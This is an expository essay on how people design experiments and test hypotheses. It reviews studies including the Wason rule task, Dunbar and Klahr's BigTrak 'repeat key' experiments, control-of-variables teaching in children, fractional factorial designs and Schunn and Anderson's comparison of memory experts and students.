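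Testing a triple takes only a few seconds, and a wrong announcement brings only some embarrassment. Announcing a rule was the most powerful test in the game, because the experimenter could tell people that "rises by two" was wrong, which no positive test could show. As Wason pointed out, real life has no such authority to consult. Outside the laboratory, negative tests can also have worse consequences than positive ones. A university that wants to know whether its admissions criteria miss good students would have to admit applicants it expects to fail. Klayman and Ha note that people who must live with the results of their tests have good reason to try what they think will work.

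### Scientists and ministers

Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared how 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers solved problems like these, looking particularly at how often each group ran experiments that could only confirm a hypothesis. They found no significant difference in reasoning skill, though the scientists should have done better if training in science taught people to test hypotheses well in general. The ministers took longer to offer a hypothesis and ran more experiments for each one they proposed.

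The scientists thus ran fewer experiments per hypothesis but did not reason measurably better. Given how Wason's students did, the scientists may have run fewer experiments because they speculated quickly, which is at least as plausible an explanation as skill.

Forty-five people are too few to show that the groups were equal. If half of all such scientists and a quarter of such ministers could solve a problem, a study of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three. The result makes a very large general advantage for scientists unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Garavan and colleagues cite similar evidence from another study, in which nearly half of 72 scientists failed to recognise a basic form of refutation as valid: if the theory is true, this will happen; it didn't happen; so the theory is false.

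The scientists in Mahoney and DeMonbreun's study were at most task experts. A chemist guessing an arbitrary rule can't use her knowledge of chemistry, and has no better idea than a minister of which rules are likely.

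## Discovering how an unfamiliar device works: searching hypotheses and experiments

When people investigate a machine designed for a purpose, rather than an arbitrary rule, they start with ideas about how such machines usually work, though these ideas may be wrong. Dunbar and Klahr studied this with BigTrak, a battery-powered toy tank with a keypad on top.

To program the tank, a person presses command keys, each followed by a number, and then GO. "Forward 5" moves it five feet, "left 15" turns it 90 degrees, and "fire 2" fires its cannon twice. Twenty undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, all with some programming experience, learned every key except one in about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the last key, RPT, meant "repeat", took a number and could appear only once in a program. The students then had up to 45 minutes to find out how it worked. They had to guess before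 trying the key, and they thought aloud throughout, but nobody told them whether they were right.

RPT followed by a number N repeats the last N instructions once. After "forward 2, left 15, fire 3", for example, RPT 2 makes the tank turn and fire again. If N is larger than the number of instructions, the whole program runs once more. Nineteen of the 20 students worked this out. On average they ran 15 programs that included RPT and three that didn't, mostly for comparison.

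### One student's session

One of the quickest students, ML, guessed that RPT would repeat the whole program as many times as he told it to. He tried "forward 2, RPT 2", expecting the tank to go six feet, but it went four. He then ran a four-step program that ended with a pause, followed by RPT 1, and the tank repeated only the pause. This suggested that the key might repeat the last step. "Forward 2, left 30, RPT 1" fitted this idea, since the tank turned twice as far. To make sure, he changed the 1 to a 4, expecting one long turn, but the tank ran the whole program twice. "That was strange," he said. He ran it again and got the same result.

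At this point ML announced the right rule. In the five programs he had run, the tank had never repeated more than the last step but less than the whole program. He then ran six more programs to check his answer, changing only the number after RPT, and was satisfied after 11 in all.

### Eight hypotheses and six kinds of experiment

At least two students proposed each of eight specific hypotheses. Dunbar and Klahr show what each predicts for a program with four steps (a, b, c, d), then RPT 2, then two more steps (e, f). Capital letters mark the repeated steps.

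| Hypothesis about RPT N | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last N steps once (true) | abcdCDef |
| Repeats the first N steps once | abcdABef |
| Repeats the Nth step once | abcdBef |
| Repeats the whole program so far once | abcdABCDef |
| Repeats the last step once | abcdDef |
| Repeats the whole program so far N times | abcdABCDABCDef |
| Repeats the last step N times | abcdDDef |
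| Repeats the steps that follow N times | abcdefEFEF |

Someone who thinks all eight hypotheses are equally likely has 3 bits of uncertainty. This program produces a different result under each hypothesis, so a single run gives all 3 bits. (If "twice" means two runs in total, not two extra, two pairs of hypotheses make the same prediction and the gain falls to 2.5 bits.) A one-step program with RPT 1 does the same thing under seven of the eight hypotheses, so it gives 0.54 bits, the same as replacing one part of the eight-part machine.

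Dunbar and Klahr divided the experiment space into six regions by program length and the size of N. The table gives the information from one example in each region and the share of experiments that the adults and a group of children, described below, each ran there. The calculation assumes that asking for the fifth step of a three-step program repeats nothing and that asking for the last five steps repeats all three.

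| Region | Example | Expected information gain | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: one step, N is 1 or 2 | a RPT 1 | 0.54 bits | 15% | 30% |
| II: several steps, N is 1 | abc RPT 1 | 1.91 bits | 25% | 21% |
| III: N is above 1 but below the number of steps | abc RPT 2 | 3.00 bits | 17% | 17% |
| IV: several steps, N equals their number | abc RPT 3 | 2.16 bits | 10% | 11% |
| V: several steps, N exceeds their number | abc RPT 5 | 2.16 bits | 20% | 7% |
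| VI: one step, N is above 2 | a RPT 6 | 1.50 bits | 13% | 14% |

A student who started with all eight hypotheses and ran a program from region III could have finished after one experiment. The students needed far more experiments because none of them started with all eight.

### From counter to selector

Seventeen of the 20 students first assumed that N was the number of times to repeat something, much as "fire 2" means fire twice. They disagreed only about whether the key repeated the whole program or the last step. Dunbar and Klahr call their shared assumption the counter frame. A frame is an outline of an explanation with slots to fill in, such as what the key repeats and how many times. The true rule belongs to the selector frame, in which N determines which steps the tank repeats. A student could switch from "the last step" to "the whole program" by changing one slot, but reaching the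 true rule required changing the role of N.

Suppose a student is deciding between the two counter hypotheses. She has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a program from region II would remove it just as well as one from region III, so she has no reason to prefer the program that separates all eight hypotheses. If she runs abc RPT 2 anyway, the tank repeats b and c, which refutes both of her hypotheses. She then has to notice for herself that the tank repeated two steps when the number was 2.

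### Theorists and experimenters

Dunbar and Klahr classed 13 students as experimenters because these students got the selector idea from the result of a region III program. They first tested counter hypotheses. When those failed, they ran programs without stating any hypothesis, changing N or the program length to see what would happen. The other seven, the theorists, thought of the selector idea without needing such a result. ML fits this description. He had seen the key repeat the last step in one program and everything in another, which no counter hypothesis allows, and he reasoned out the rest.

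| Average per student | 7 theorists | 13 experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 11.4 | 24.5 |
| Experiments | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| Experiments with a stated hypothesis | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Experiments without one | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Different hypotheses | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The theorists' strategy may not be why they ran half as many experiments, because the researchers sorted the students afterwards, by how they had found the answer. If 20 equally able students all searched their memories first and explored freely only when that failed, a few might happen to think of the selector idea early and stop, while the rest went on experimenting. Those few would be classed as theorists and would have run fewer experiments, although they were only luckier. The real theorists may also have known more, for example if they had used programming commands in which a number picks out lines of code. And since all 20 students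 in the study were undergraduates, the comparison doesn't show how experts differ from novices.

Dunbar and Klahr's second study is better evidence that having the right idea reduces the number of experiments needed. Ten more undergraduates learned to use the tank, but before trying RPT they had to list ways it might work. The researchers asked for their own ideas, then for ideas other people might have proposed, and finally for ideas the tank's designers might have considered. The students listed an average of 4.2 hypotheses. Eight began with a counter, but seven went on to propose a selector, and five listed the true rule. All ten then solved the problem, after an average of 5.7 experiments and 6.2 minutes. The five who hadn't listed the rule found it only after running a program from region III.

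These students were not the same as the first 20, and they were asked questions that suggested the obvious answer might be wrong. The count of experiments also excludes the effort of making the lists. Still, both groups came from the same university and had the same training on the tank, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop from about 15 experiments to 6. When asked for alternatives, half of the second group came up with the true rule from memory, whereas nobody in the first group offered it as a first guess. Knowledge apparently reduces the number of experiments people need only when it comes to mind.

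### What children did with the same results

The 22 children, aged 8 to 11, had each taken 45 hours of lessons in Logo, a programming language similar to the tank's. Only two found the rule, although 14, including those two, were certain they had. The children ran about 11 experiments each, fewer than the adults' 15.

Their choice of experiments explains little of this failure. Applying the table's figures to each group's mix of experiments gives an average of about 1.7 bits per experiment for the children and 1.9 for the adults. Both groups ran 17% of their experiments in region III, the most informative one. But the children interpreted the results differently from the adults. When RPT 2 repeated a program only once, some children decided that the key repeated things N − 1 times, or N/2 times. Three children saw the tank repeat the last two steps and concluded that it always repeated those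 two steps N times.

Each of these ideas fitted the latest result, but the children didn't check whether it fitted the earlier ones. Even when they knew of evidence against their hypothesis, they said the tank usually worked the way they thought. The adults didn't drop a hypothesis after one result contradicted it either, but they tried to understand what had gone wrong. They learned more from much the same experiments and were more willing to give up the counter frame.

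### Discovery as a procedure

Dunbar and Klahr describe what both groups did with a model called Scientific Discovery as Dual Search. It has three main processes:

1. Search the hypothesis space. Recall a frame from memory or, if none comes to mind, run experiments until a pattern suggests one. Fill its slots from existing knowledge or from results, until the hypothesis is specific enough to make a prediction.
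2. Test the hypothesis. Choose which part of it to examine, design an experiment that bears on that part, predict the outcome, run the experiment and compare.
3. Evaluate the evidence. Accept the hypothesis and stop, keep it and return to step 2 for another test, or reject it and return to step 1 for a new slot value or a new frame.

In this model, experiments are part of step 1, where they can suggest a frame or fill a slot, as well as step 2, their only place in the textbook picture of science. The programs that experimenters ran without a hypothesis belonged to step 1, so they were not failed tests.

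Expected information gain applies most directly to step 2, once step 1 has produced some hypotheses. The model doesn't specify how much evidence is enough in step 3, or how people remember and use earlier results. It therefore describes a session afterwards better than it predicts how many experiments a particular person will need.

### When someone suggests the wrong rule

In a 1993 study, Klahr, Anne Fay and Dunbar gave 64 people a computer version of the tank and suggested a rule for the repeat key. The suggested rule was always wrong, and it came sometimes from the same frame as the true rule and sometimes from the other one. Klahr (1994), in *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, reports that 83% of Carnegie Mellon students found the true rule, compared with 65% of community college students, 53% of sixth graders (about 11 years old) and 33% of third graders (about 9).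 The gap came from problems where the true rule was implausible, which 56% of adults but only 13% of children solved.

In this study the adults did choose better experiments. The shortest program that separates all the common hypotheses has three steps and RPT 2. In an earlier report on this research, *Are There Developmental Milestones in Scientific Reasoning?*, Fay, Klahr and Dunbar (1990) found that adults were five times as likely as chance to run such a program, while children were less likely than chance. Klahr adds that adults used heuristics such as filling a program with different commands to see which ones the tank repeated.

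The children were also less open to the selector idea. When the researchers suggested a selector rule, all the adults accepted it or another selector as a possibility before their first experiment, compared with 63% of the sixth graders and 12% of the third graders. Yet the children did well when the true rule was a counter, which suggests that their poor designs were not the main obstacle. (Counters are also easier to discover with a poor design, because even a one-step program with a large N makes the repetition obvious.)

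### A simulated genetics laboratory

Dunbar (1989), in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, used a laboratory task closer to real research than the toy tank. He based it on a famous discovery by Jacques Monod and François Jacob, and wrote it up at greater length in 1993. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that break down lactose, a sugar, only when lactose is present. Monod and Jacob discovered that certain genes hold back production until the enzymes are needed.

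Twenty undergraduates who had taken one biology course learned to run simulated experiments in which they removed genes and varied the amount of lactose. Their training examples all showed activation, where one gene switches others on. They then had to find out how three new genes, called I, O and P, controlled an enzyme. I and O inhibited the enzyme, keeping it off, and P had no effect.

All the students began by looking for an activator. In their first three experiments, eighteen of them removed each gene in turn, expecting enzyme production to stop when the activator was missing. Production never stopped; removing I or O resulted in a large amount of enzyme, and removing P changed nothing.

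Six students then changed their criterion for success and decided that P must be the activator because bacteria without it produced the least enzyme. They overlooked that normal bacteria, which have P, produced no more. Seven kept searching for a combination that would stop production and eventually gave up. The other seven set out to explain the strange results, and five of them discovered inhibition. They tried giving the bacteria no lactose, which students looking for an activator considered pointless, and found that bacteria without I or O produced the enzyme anyway.

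The students ran an average of 16 experiments, with no significant difference between those who succeeded and those who failed. With only five successes, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. But the two groups differed much more clearly in what they were trying to find out than in how many experiments they ran.

Dunbar tested this explanation with another 20 students by making P a real activator, so they could reach their first goal. Nineteen found that P was an activator, and 14 also discovered inhibition, compared with five in the first group. They averaged 15 experiments, about as many as the first group, although they had two mechanisms to find. Dunbar concludes that the goal of producing a particular result, more than attachment to a hypothesis, had kept the first group from seeing the alternative. Alternatively, finding one activator may have made it easier to see that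 the other two genes behaved differently.

### More spaces for a harder problem

In *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 2000), 22 undergraduates programmed a simulated milk truck that made deliveries to six houses. An unknown command with three settings sorted the last N steps of the route, either by house number or by the type of action, in ascending or descending order. Half the students worked out what the command did, taking between 30 and 179 minutes. Those who gave up had worked longer than the solvers and run slightly more experiments.

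Students had a hypothesis in mind for only 39% of their experiments, compared with more than 70% in the first BigTrak study. Even those who solved the task had one for only 51% of theirs. The command's name, the Greek letter delta, gave no clue to its function, so students had little to search for in memory.

In *Exploration in the Experiment Space*, Trickett, Trafton and Raymond (1998) gave students small puzzles, such as finding which of three switches had no effect on a simulated rollercoaster. They concluded that collecting data systematically may help people solve such problems even when they aren't testing an explicit hypothesis.

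The milk truck task also led Schunn and Klahr to their four spaces in 1995. Early on, students described what they saw one step at a time, noting that the third step had moved to fourth place and the fourth to fifth. Later they described the same kind of result as the last five steps changing order. They had changed how they represented the data, and someone still following single steps would have trouble thinking of a sorting rule. Students also invented new kinds of experiment, such as running one program five times and changing only the number. After that they could design good experiments quickly, because they only had to choose the settings.

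Participants wrote shorter programs when they were confused and longer ones when their predictions were correct. Schunn and Klahr propose that people look for an experiment that distinguishes between hypotheses only when they have more than one in mind.

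## Learning to change one thing at a time: children, students and simulated systems

The milk-truck students who changed only the number from one run to the next were using the control-of-variables strategy, which compares two conditions that differ in only one variable. Kuhn and Dean (2005) point out in *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* that this strategy has received most of the attention in research on how scientific reasoning develops. The strategy is also a good candidate for a general skill of experimenting.

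### Two balls on two ramps

Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, gave children two wooden ramps and asked what affects how far a ball rolls. The children could change four things about each ramp. Here are two ways to test whether the surface matters:

| | Confounded: first ramp | Confounded: second ramp | Controlled: first ramp | Controlled: second ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
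| Surface | smooth | rough | smooth | rough |
| Slope | steep | shallow | steep | steep |
| Length of run | short | long | short | short |
| Ball | golf | rubber | golf | golf |

If the ball on the first ramp rolls farther in the confounded comparison, the reason could be any of the four differences or some combination of them. In the controlled comparison, the reason could only be the surface or chance variation between rolls.

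A person has to hold constant only the variables that might affect the result. Someone who already knows that golf balls and rubber balls roll equally far on these ramps can use one of each and still make a fair comparison. An expert's experiment may therefore look careless to a novice because the expert has not controlled for differences they had already ruled out.

The study included 87 children aged seven to ten, who worked with ramps, springs or objects sinking in water. The researchers always told them which variable to test. Even so, only 26% of the second graders' first comparisons were controlled, rising to 48% for fourth graders. (Choosing at random among comparisons that at least varied the right thing would have given 8%.)

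One group then had a short lesson. The experimenter set up good and bad comparisons, asked whether each was good, and explained why it was or wasn't. A second group had no lesson but answered questions about why they had designed each test that way and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. A third group only experimented. In the group with the lesson, the share of controlled comparisons rose from 34% to 65% and was still above 60% a week later with different equipment. The other two groups did not improve significantly.

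Practice may have helped so little because a badly designed experiment still produces a result. The ball rolls down the ramp whether or not the comparison is confounded, so the child gets no sign that the design was poor. If so, years of running experiments won't necessarily make people better at designing them, unless someone or something exposes the bad designs.

Many children thought of the strategy without the lesson. In the group that only answered questions, 63% used it and explained it correctly at least once, almost as many as the 70% in the taught group. But after first using it, they didn't use it on 68% of their later trials, compared with 24% for the taught children. The lesson seems to have helped children keep using the strategy more than it helped them think of it.

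There is also some evidence here, though not as strong as I would like, that running better experiments can substitute for running more of them. To make up for the time the lesson took, Chen and Klahr had the other children run extra comparisons, so the taught children ran 16 each and the other groups 20 and 28. Yet only the taught children became significantly better at predicting what different ramps, springs and objects would do.

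 The difference in improvement between the groups could be chance (p = 0.09), and the taught children had also watched the experimenter's examples.

### How far the lesson carries, and how long it lasts

Seven months later, some of the children took a written test on other subjects, such as growing plants, baking cookies and selling drinks, in which they judged whether each of 15 comparisons was a good test. Among the older children, 79% of those who had been taught got at least 13 right, compared with 15% of their classmates. Among the younger children the figures were 40% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The classmates had not taken part in the original study, whose participants were volunteers, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

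Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, ran a larger comparison with 112 third and fourth graders. They left out eight who already knew the strategy and divided the rest into two groups of 52. After a lesson like the earlier one, 77% of one group designed at least three controlled experiments out of four, compared with 23% of the other group, who had experimented for themselves without feedback.

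A week later, the children criticised two science-fair posters that described flawed experiments. Those who had mastered the strategy from the lesson averaged 12.5 valid criticisms, and those who had worked it out for themselves averaged 13.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children who hadn't mastered it averaged eight or nine. Klahr and Nigam concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it.

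But nobody assigned children at random to master the strategy, and brighter children may have been both more likely to master it and better at criticising posters. It is fairer to compare all the children who had the lesson with all those who didn't, because chance alone decided who had it. Combining the published averages gives about 11.5 criticisms per child with the lesson and 10.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance with 52 children in each group. The lesson greatly improved the children's designs, but its effect on their wider scientific judgement was small at best.

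Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist who had long studied how children learn to experiment, objected that a single session gives little evidence of lasting use. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed three groups of fourth graders, with 15 in each. One group worked for 12 sessions over ten weeks on problems that required the strategy. Another did the same after a lesson, and the third had only the lesson. Dean and Kuhn concluded that the lesson was neither necessary nor sufficient for children to learn the strategy firmly and retain it. The groups were too small to rule out that the lesson helped, but the study suggests that long practice can succeed where one session of practice fails.

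Kuhn and Dean's earlier study suggests another reason why children fail to control variables. They advised low-achieving sixth graders to investigate one factor at a time, without telling them to keep the others constant, and the children controlled the other factors more often. Some of the children may have already known how to make a fair comparison but not been trying to answer a question that required one. The children in the ramp study didn't have this problem because the researchers chose their question.

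Lorch, Lorch and colleagues (2010), in *Learning the Control of Variables Strategy in Higher and Lower Achieving Classrooms*, tested a lesson and experimenting, separately and together, with 797 fourth graders in 36 classrooms. Classes that had both the lesson and the experimenting gained the most, followed by those that had only the lesson and then those that only experimented. The lesson-only classes also spent less time on the subject. All three groups kept their gains five months later. The lesson mainly taught children to keep the other variables constant, while experimenting mainly taught them to vary the one they were asking about, so they did learn something from experimenting without instruction.

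The best overall estimate of how much teaching helps comes from *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016), which combined 72 studies with 5,355 students. Teaching raised scores by 0.61 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.69), which means the average taught student does better than about 73% of untaught students. The estimate excludes 11 extreme results, several of which came from small or poorly controlled comparisons. Including them would have raised it to 0.77.

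Stating the rule explicitly made no clear difference to how well a lesson worked. Lessons did better when they included demonstrations of good experiments (0.69, against 0.48 without) or made students notice that their own experiments couldn't answer the question (0.80, against 0.53 without). Nearly all the lessons that made students notice this also included demonstrations, so it is hard to say which helped. Students did about as well when the test used different content from the lesson, which is some evidence that they learned a general skill. However, 87% of the comparisons tested students on the last day of teaching or the day after.

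The strategy probably doesn't explain most of an expert's advantage, because many children can learn it in one session, whereas expertise takes years. But adults don't always use it or draw valid conclusions from it. Chen and Klahr cite a 1995 study by Kuhn and colleagues in which fewer than three-quarters of adults' inferences were valid even after 20 sessions, so trained scientists could still do better than other adults.

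### Seven changes to a cup of coffee

Changing one thing at a time isn't always the most efficient method. Suppose a café owner has seven possible changes to her coffee and can brew eight cups for a taster to score. She could brew one cup the usual way and seven with a different change in each. She would then estimate the effect of each change by subtracting the usual cup's score from the score of the cup with that change.

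The scores vary a little even between identical cups. If the variance of a single score is σ² (the square of its standard deviation, σ), the variance of her estimate is:

σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Or she could use a fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations. An × means she makes the change in that cup.

| Cup | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
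| 1 | | | | × | × | × | |
| 2 | × | | | | | × | × |
| 3 | | × | | | × | | × |
| 4 | × | × | | × | | | |
| 5 | | | × | × | | | × |
| 6 | × | | × | | × | | |
| 7 | | × | × | | | × | |
| 8 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |

Four cups have change A and four don't. Each of the other changes appears in two of the four cups with A and two of the four without it, so their separate effects cancel out when she compares the two averages. The same is true for B to G. Every estimate now uses all eight cups, and its variance is:

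σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

This is a quarter of the variance for the same number of cups. If cups brewed the same way typically differ from their average by 4 points, the typical error in each estimate falls from 5.7 points to 2.8. To do as well by changing one thing at a time, she would need at least 27 cups, six brewed the usual way and three with each change.

The drawback is that she can mistake an interaction for a simple effect. Suppose A is a finer grind, B is hotter water and D is a warmed cup. A and B together add 10 points, but none of the seven changes affects the score by itself. Cups 4 and 8, which have both A and B, score 10 points more than the rest. Both of those cups also have D, so the four cups with D average 5 points more than the four without it. She would wrongly conclude that warming the cup adds 5 points.

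Changing one thing at a time would have given her the right answer about the warmed cup, but she would also have concluded that neither the grind nor the water matters, and so missed the 10 points. If she suspected that grind and temperature work together, brewing another cup with A and B but not D would help her check. Someone who knows coffee is more likely to suspect this, so knowledge of the field can make the more efficient design safer to use.

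### When few things matter

Testing several variables at once also saves experiments when most of the variables have no effect. Suppose a lamp lights if at least one working switch is on, and each of six switches has a 10% chance of working. Testing one switch gives 0.47 bits of information. Testing all six together gives almost 1 bit, because the chance that the lamp lights is 47%. If each switch has a 50% chance of working, testing one gives a full bit, while testing two together gives only 0.81.

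Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing One or Multiple*, found that people were more likely to test several variables at once when few of them were causes, and to change one at a time when many were. Some people still tested one at a time when causes were rare, perhaps because they were following a rule from school or preferred results that were easy to interpret.

### Microworlds

A microworld is a computer-simulated system that a person explores by changing inputs and watching outputs. Here is a small one with three sliders, A, B and C, and two gauges, X and Y:

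next X = X + 2A + B

next Y = 0.9 × Y + 10B

The person can't see these equations. Each trial starts with X at 20 and Y at 100, and she can leave a slider at 0 or set it to 1.

| Sliders set to 1 | X after one step | Y after one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 |
| A | 22 | 90 |
| B | 21 | 100 |
| C | 20 | 90 |

The first trial, in which she changes nothing, shows that Y falls by itself. Comparing the other trials with it shows that A raises X by 2, B raises X by 1 and Y by 10, and C does nothing. Without the first trial, she might think that B has no effect on Y, since Y stays at 100, and that A and C lower it. (To learn that Y loses a tenth of its value each time, and not a fixed 10, she needs another trial from a different starting value.)

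Even if she knows that the sliders' effects add up, she has to work out four numbers for each gauge, namely how much it changes on its own and the effect of each of the three sliders. She therefore needs four trials, however intelligent she is, unless she already knows something more about the system.

She could also find all three effects in four trials by changing no sliders, then A and B, then B and C, then A and C. X would come out at 20, 23, 21 and 22, and she could solve simultaneous equations to get the effects. These trials contain the same information as the ones in the table, but few people could work out the answer in their heads. In a system without random variation, the main benefit of changing one thing at a time is that it makes the results easier to interpret.

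In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) studied how students explore such a system. Students changed four properties of the water in a simulated tank of sea animals, including temperature and salt, and watched the numbers of four species. Some knew from the start which numbers they would have to reach, while others were free to explore. Those who explored freely learned more about how the system worked and did better when the researchers later set a new target. Students with a target from the start tended to concentrate on reaching it, much as the students in Dunbar's genetics laboratory kept trying to make an enzyme stop.

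### Intelligence and the number of trials

More intelligent people tend to do better in microworlds. *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with more than 13,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance. The link is substantial but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. It also doesn't show whether the more intelligent participants chose better trials, needed fewer of them or learned more from each one.

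Computer logs are useful for studying this strategy because they record every slider a person moves. In 2012 the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds included an air conditioner with unlabelled controls, and students had to find out how these affected temperature and humidity. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-Generated Log-File Analyses as a Window into Students' Minds?*, analysed the logs of about 16,000 students. Those who varied one control at a time did much better on this problem and on the problem-solving test as a whole. The strategy seems to be associated with a broader ability, although the air conditioner was the kind of problem it suits best.

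In *g's Little Helpers* (2022), Lotz, Greiff and colleagues studied two strategies, changing one input at a time and changing none. They found that using these strategies statistically accounted for at least part of the link between intelligence and success. So intelligent students seem to do better partly because they choose more useful trials. The analysis can't prove this, since understanding the task better may lead students both to explore more sensibly and to answer more questions correctly.

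Greiff, Niepel and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Students' Performance in a Computer-Based Assessment of Complex Problem Solving*, studied 1,476 Finnish ninth graders and found a pattern in the number of trials similar to the one for the simulated particles. Students who intervened very often did worse, and those who sometimes just watched the system did better, even after the researchers allowed for use of the one-at-a-time strategy. This fits the idea that capable people need fewer trials, but here too, students may have run extra trials because they were confused.

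In *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* (2018), Molnár and Csapó analysed the logs of 4,371 Hungarian students aged 9 to 18. Some students collected all the information they needed to solve the problem but, like the children with BigTrak, drew the wrong conclusion from it. Students who deliberately used the one-at-a-time strategy did better than those who used it without seeming to realise what they were doing.

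The evidence is mixed on whether low or high achievers gain more from being taught to control variables. Schwichow and colleagues describe a study by Klahr and Li in which both groups were equally able to learn the skill, and two by Zohar and colleagues in which low achievers gained more. But Lorch and colleagues found larger gains in higher-achieving schools under all three kinds of teaching. Those schools also had wealthier families and spent more time on science, so ability may not have caused the difference.

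Together, these studies support the idea that more capable people choose more useful trials and learn more from them. They give less support to the claim that more capable people need fewer trials, because microworld tests usually give everyone a limited time to explore and then score what they have learned. To measure the difference in trials needed directly, researchers would have to let people continue until they reached the same level of understanding and count how many trials each person took.

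## Professional scientists and students given the same research problem

Schunn and Anderson gave professional psychologists and students the same research problem, let them experiment until they thought they had the answer, and counted the experiments. Few studies test as directly whether experts need fewer experiments than students.

Ten of the participants were professors of psychology. Four were domain experts because they studied memory, the subject of the problem. The other six, the task experts, worked in social or developmental psychology. The two groups had published about the same number of journal articles (averages of 41 and 36), but the domain experts averaged 20 publications on memory and the task experts 1.5. The novices were 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon, none of whom had taken a course in psychological research methods.

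The problem was to explain the spacing effect. Someone who studies in three separate 20-minute sessions usually remembers more later than someone who studies for an hour without a break. Memory researchers didn't know why, so the domain experts couldn't simply recall the answer. Everyone read simplified versions of two theories:

- **Shifting context.** People associate what they learn with the context they learn it in, which gradually changes. Spaced sessions create associations with more varied contexts, so one of them is more likely to resemble the context of the test.
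- **Frequency regularity.** The mind estimates how long it will need a memory from how far apart the study sessions were. People therefore forget closely spaced material quickly and widely spaced material slowly.

Participants had to find out whether one, both or neither of the theories was right.

### The simulated laboratory

The experiments took place on a computer, where imaginary groups of people studied a list of words and later took a test. Participants could change how many times the groups studied the list, how long they waited between sessions, and whether their room or mood changed between sessions. Participants could also change the kind of test, the delay before it, and whether it took place in the same context as the studying. One experiment could vary up to four of these six variables, in a factorial design that covered every combination.

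Participants predicted the score for each combination before seeing the results, so larger experiments took more work. The computer then showed scores from a formula based loosely on memory research, with up to two percentage points of random error.

Schunn and Anderson, in *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, give an example with 12 conditions. The figures are the percentages of words recalled.

| Where the group studied | Time between sessions | Test after 5 minutes | Test after 20 minutes | Test after 2 hours |
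|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room each time | 5 minutes | 33 | 15 | 5 |
| Same room each time | 20 minutes | 49 | 32 | 17 |
| Different rooms | 5 minutes | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Different rooms | 20 minutes | 48 | 34 | 17 |

Changing rooms made almost no difference, which is strong evidence against the shifting-context explanation. Wider spacing improved scores at every delay and slowed forgetting. In the same-room groups, scores fell by 85% between the earliest and latest tests with five-minute spacing, and by 65% with 20-minute spacing. Separate experiments on rooms, spacing and delay could have shown the effect of each variable, but not that spacing affects the rate of forgetting.

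### How many experiments each group ran

| Group | People | Experiments each | Minutes each | Minutes per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 4 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 13 |
| Task experts | 6 | 4.8 | 38.0 | 8 |
| Students with higher maths scores | 14 | 5.6 | 36.3 | 6 |
| Students with lower maths scores | 16 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 6 |

The domain experts ran about half as many experiments as the students. The task experts ran almost as many as the students, despite their years of designing experiments. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that knowing about memory reduced the number of experiments a good deal, while general research experience reduced it very little.

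The evidence for this is weak, though. The four domain experts ran only 11 experiments between them, and the difference between the two groups of professors reached only p < 0.2, a threshold Schunn and Anderson (1997) used instead of the usual 0.05 because the groups were so small. Their paper, *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, also gives the standard errors, which show how far each average might be off by chance. From these, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the average number of experiments runs from 4.5 fewer for the domain experts to 0.5 more. There is stronger evidence for the gap between the domain experts and the students. The same kind of calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02, although a standard error based on four people is itself unreliable.

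Unlike many of Wason's students, the domain experts didn't keep their number of experiments low by stopping too soon. All four correctly concluded that the shifting-context theory was wrong, and a far smaller share of the other participants did.

The students were also more willing than the professors to accept the frequency regularity theory. The simulation's results mostly fit the theory, but it couldn't explain why spacing had no effect when the test was completing a word from its beginning. The theory also implied that people should remember best when the delay before the test matched the time between sessions, and they didn't. The professors were more likely to notice these problems.

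### Fewer experiments, but probably more data

The domain experts also ran larger experiments than the task experts. The task experts varied at most two things at a time, usually with two values each, so a typical experiment had at most four conditions. They ran an average of 4.8 experiments each, or about 19 conditions per person. The domain experts ran an average of 2.8 experiments each, so they would have tested more conditions in total if their experiments averaged seven or more.

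The domain experts' experiments probably needed more people in total. Schunn and Anderson warn that the size of these designs may shock readers from other fields, and add that 20 or more conditions are not uncommon in this area of memory research. Participants who asked learned that each condition had 20 people. At that rate, 2.8 experiments with 12 conditions each would take about 670 people, while 4.8 experiments with four conditions each would take about 380.

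The study suggests that experts gather more evidence in each round. It doesn't show that they need less evidence. A real laboratory would save time this way if every round took weeks, but it might have to recruit more volunteers.

According to Schunn and Anderson (1998), in *Scientific Discovery*, large designs produced tables that often overwhelmed the students, though the domain experts could interpret theirs. Half the students tried to vary more than four variables at once, which the program didn't allow. The task experts' small experiments made sense for people who didn't know which variables were likely to affect each other.

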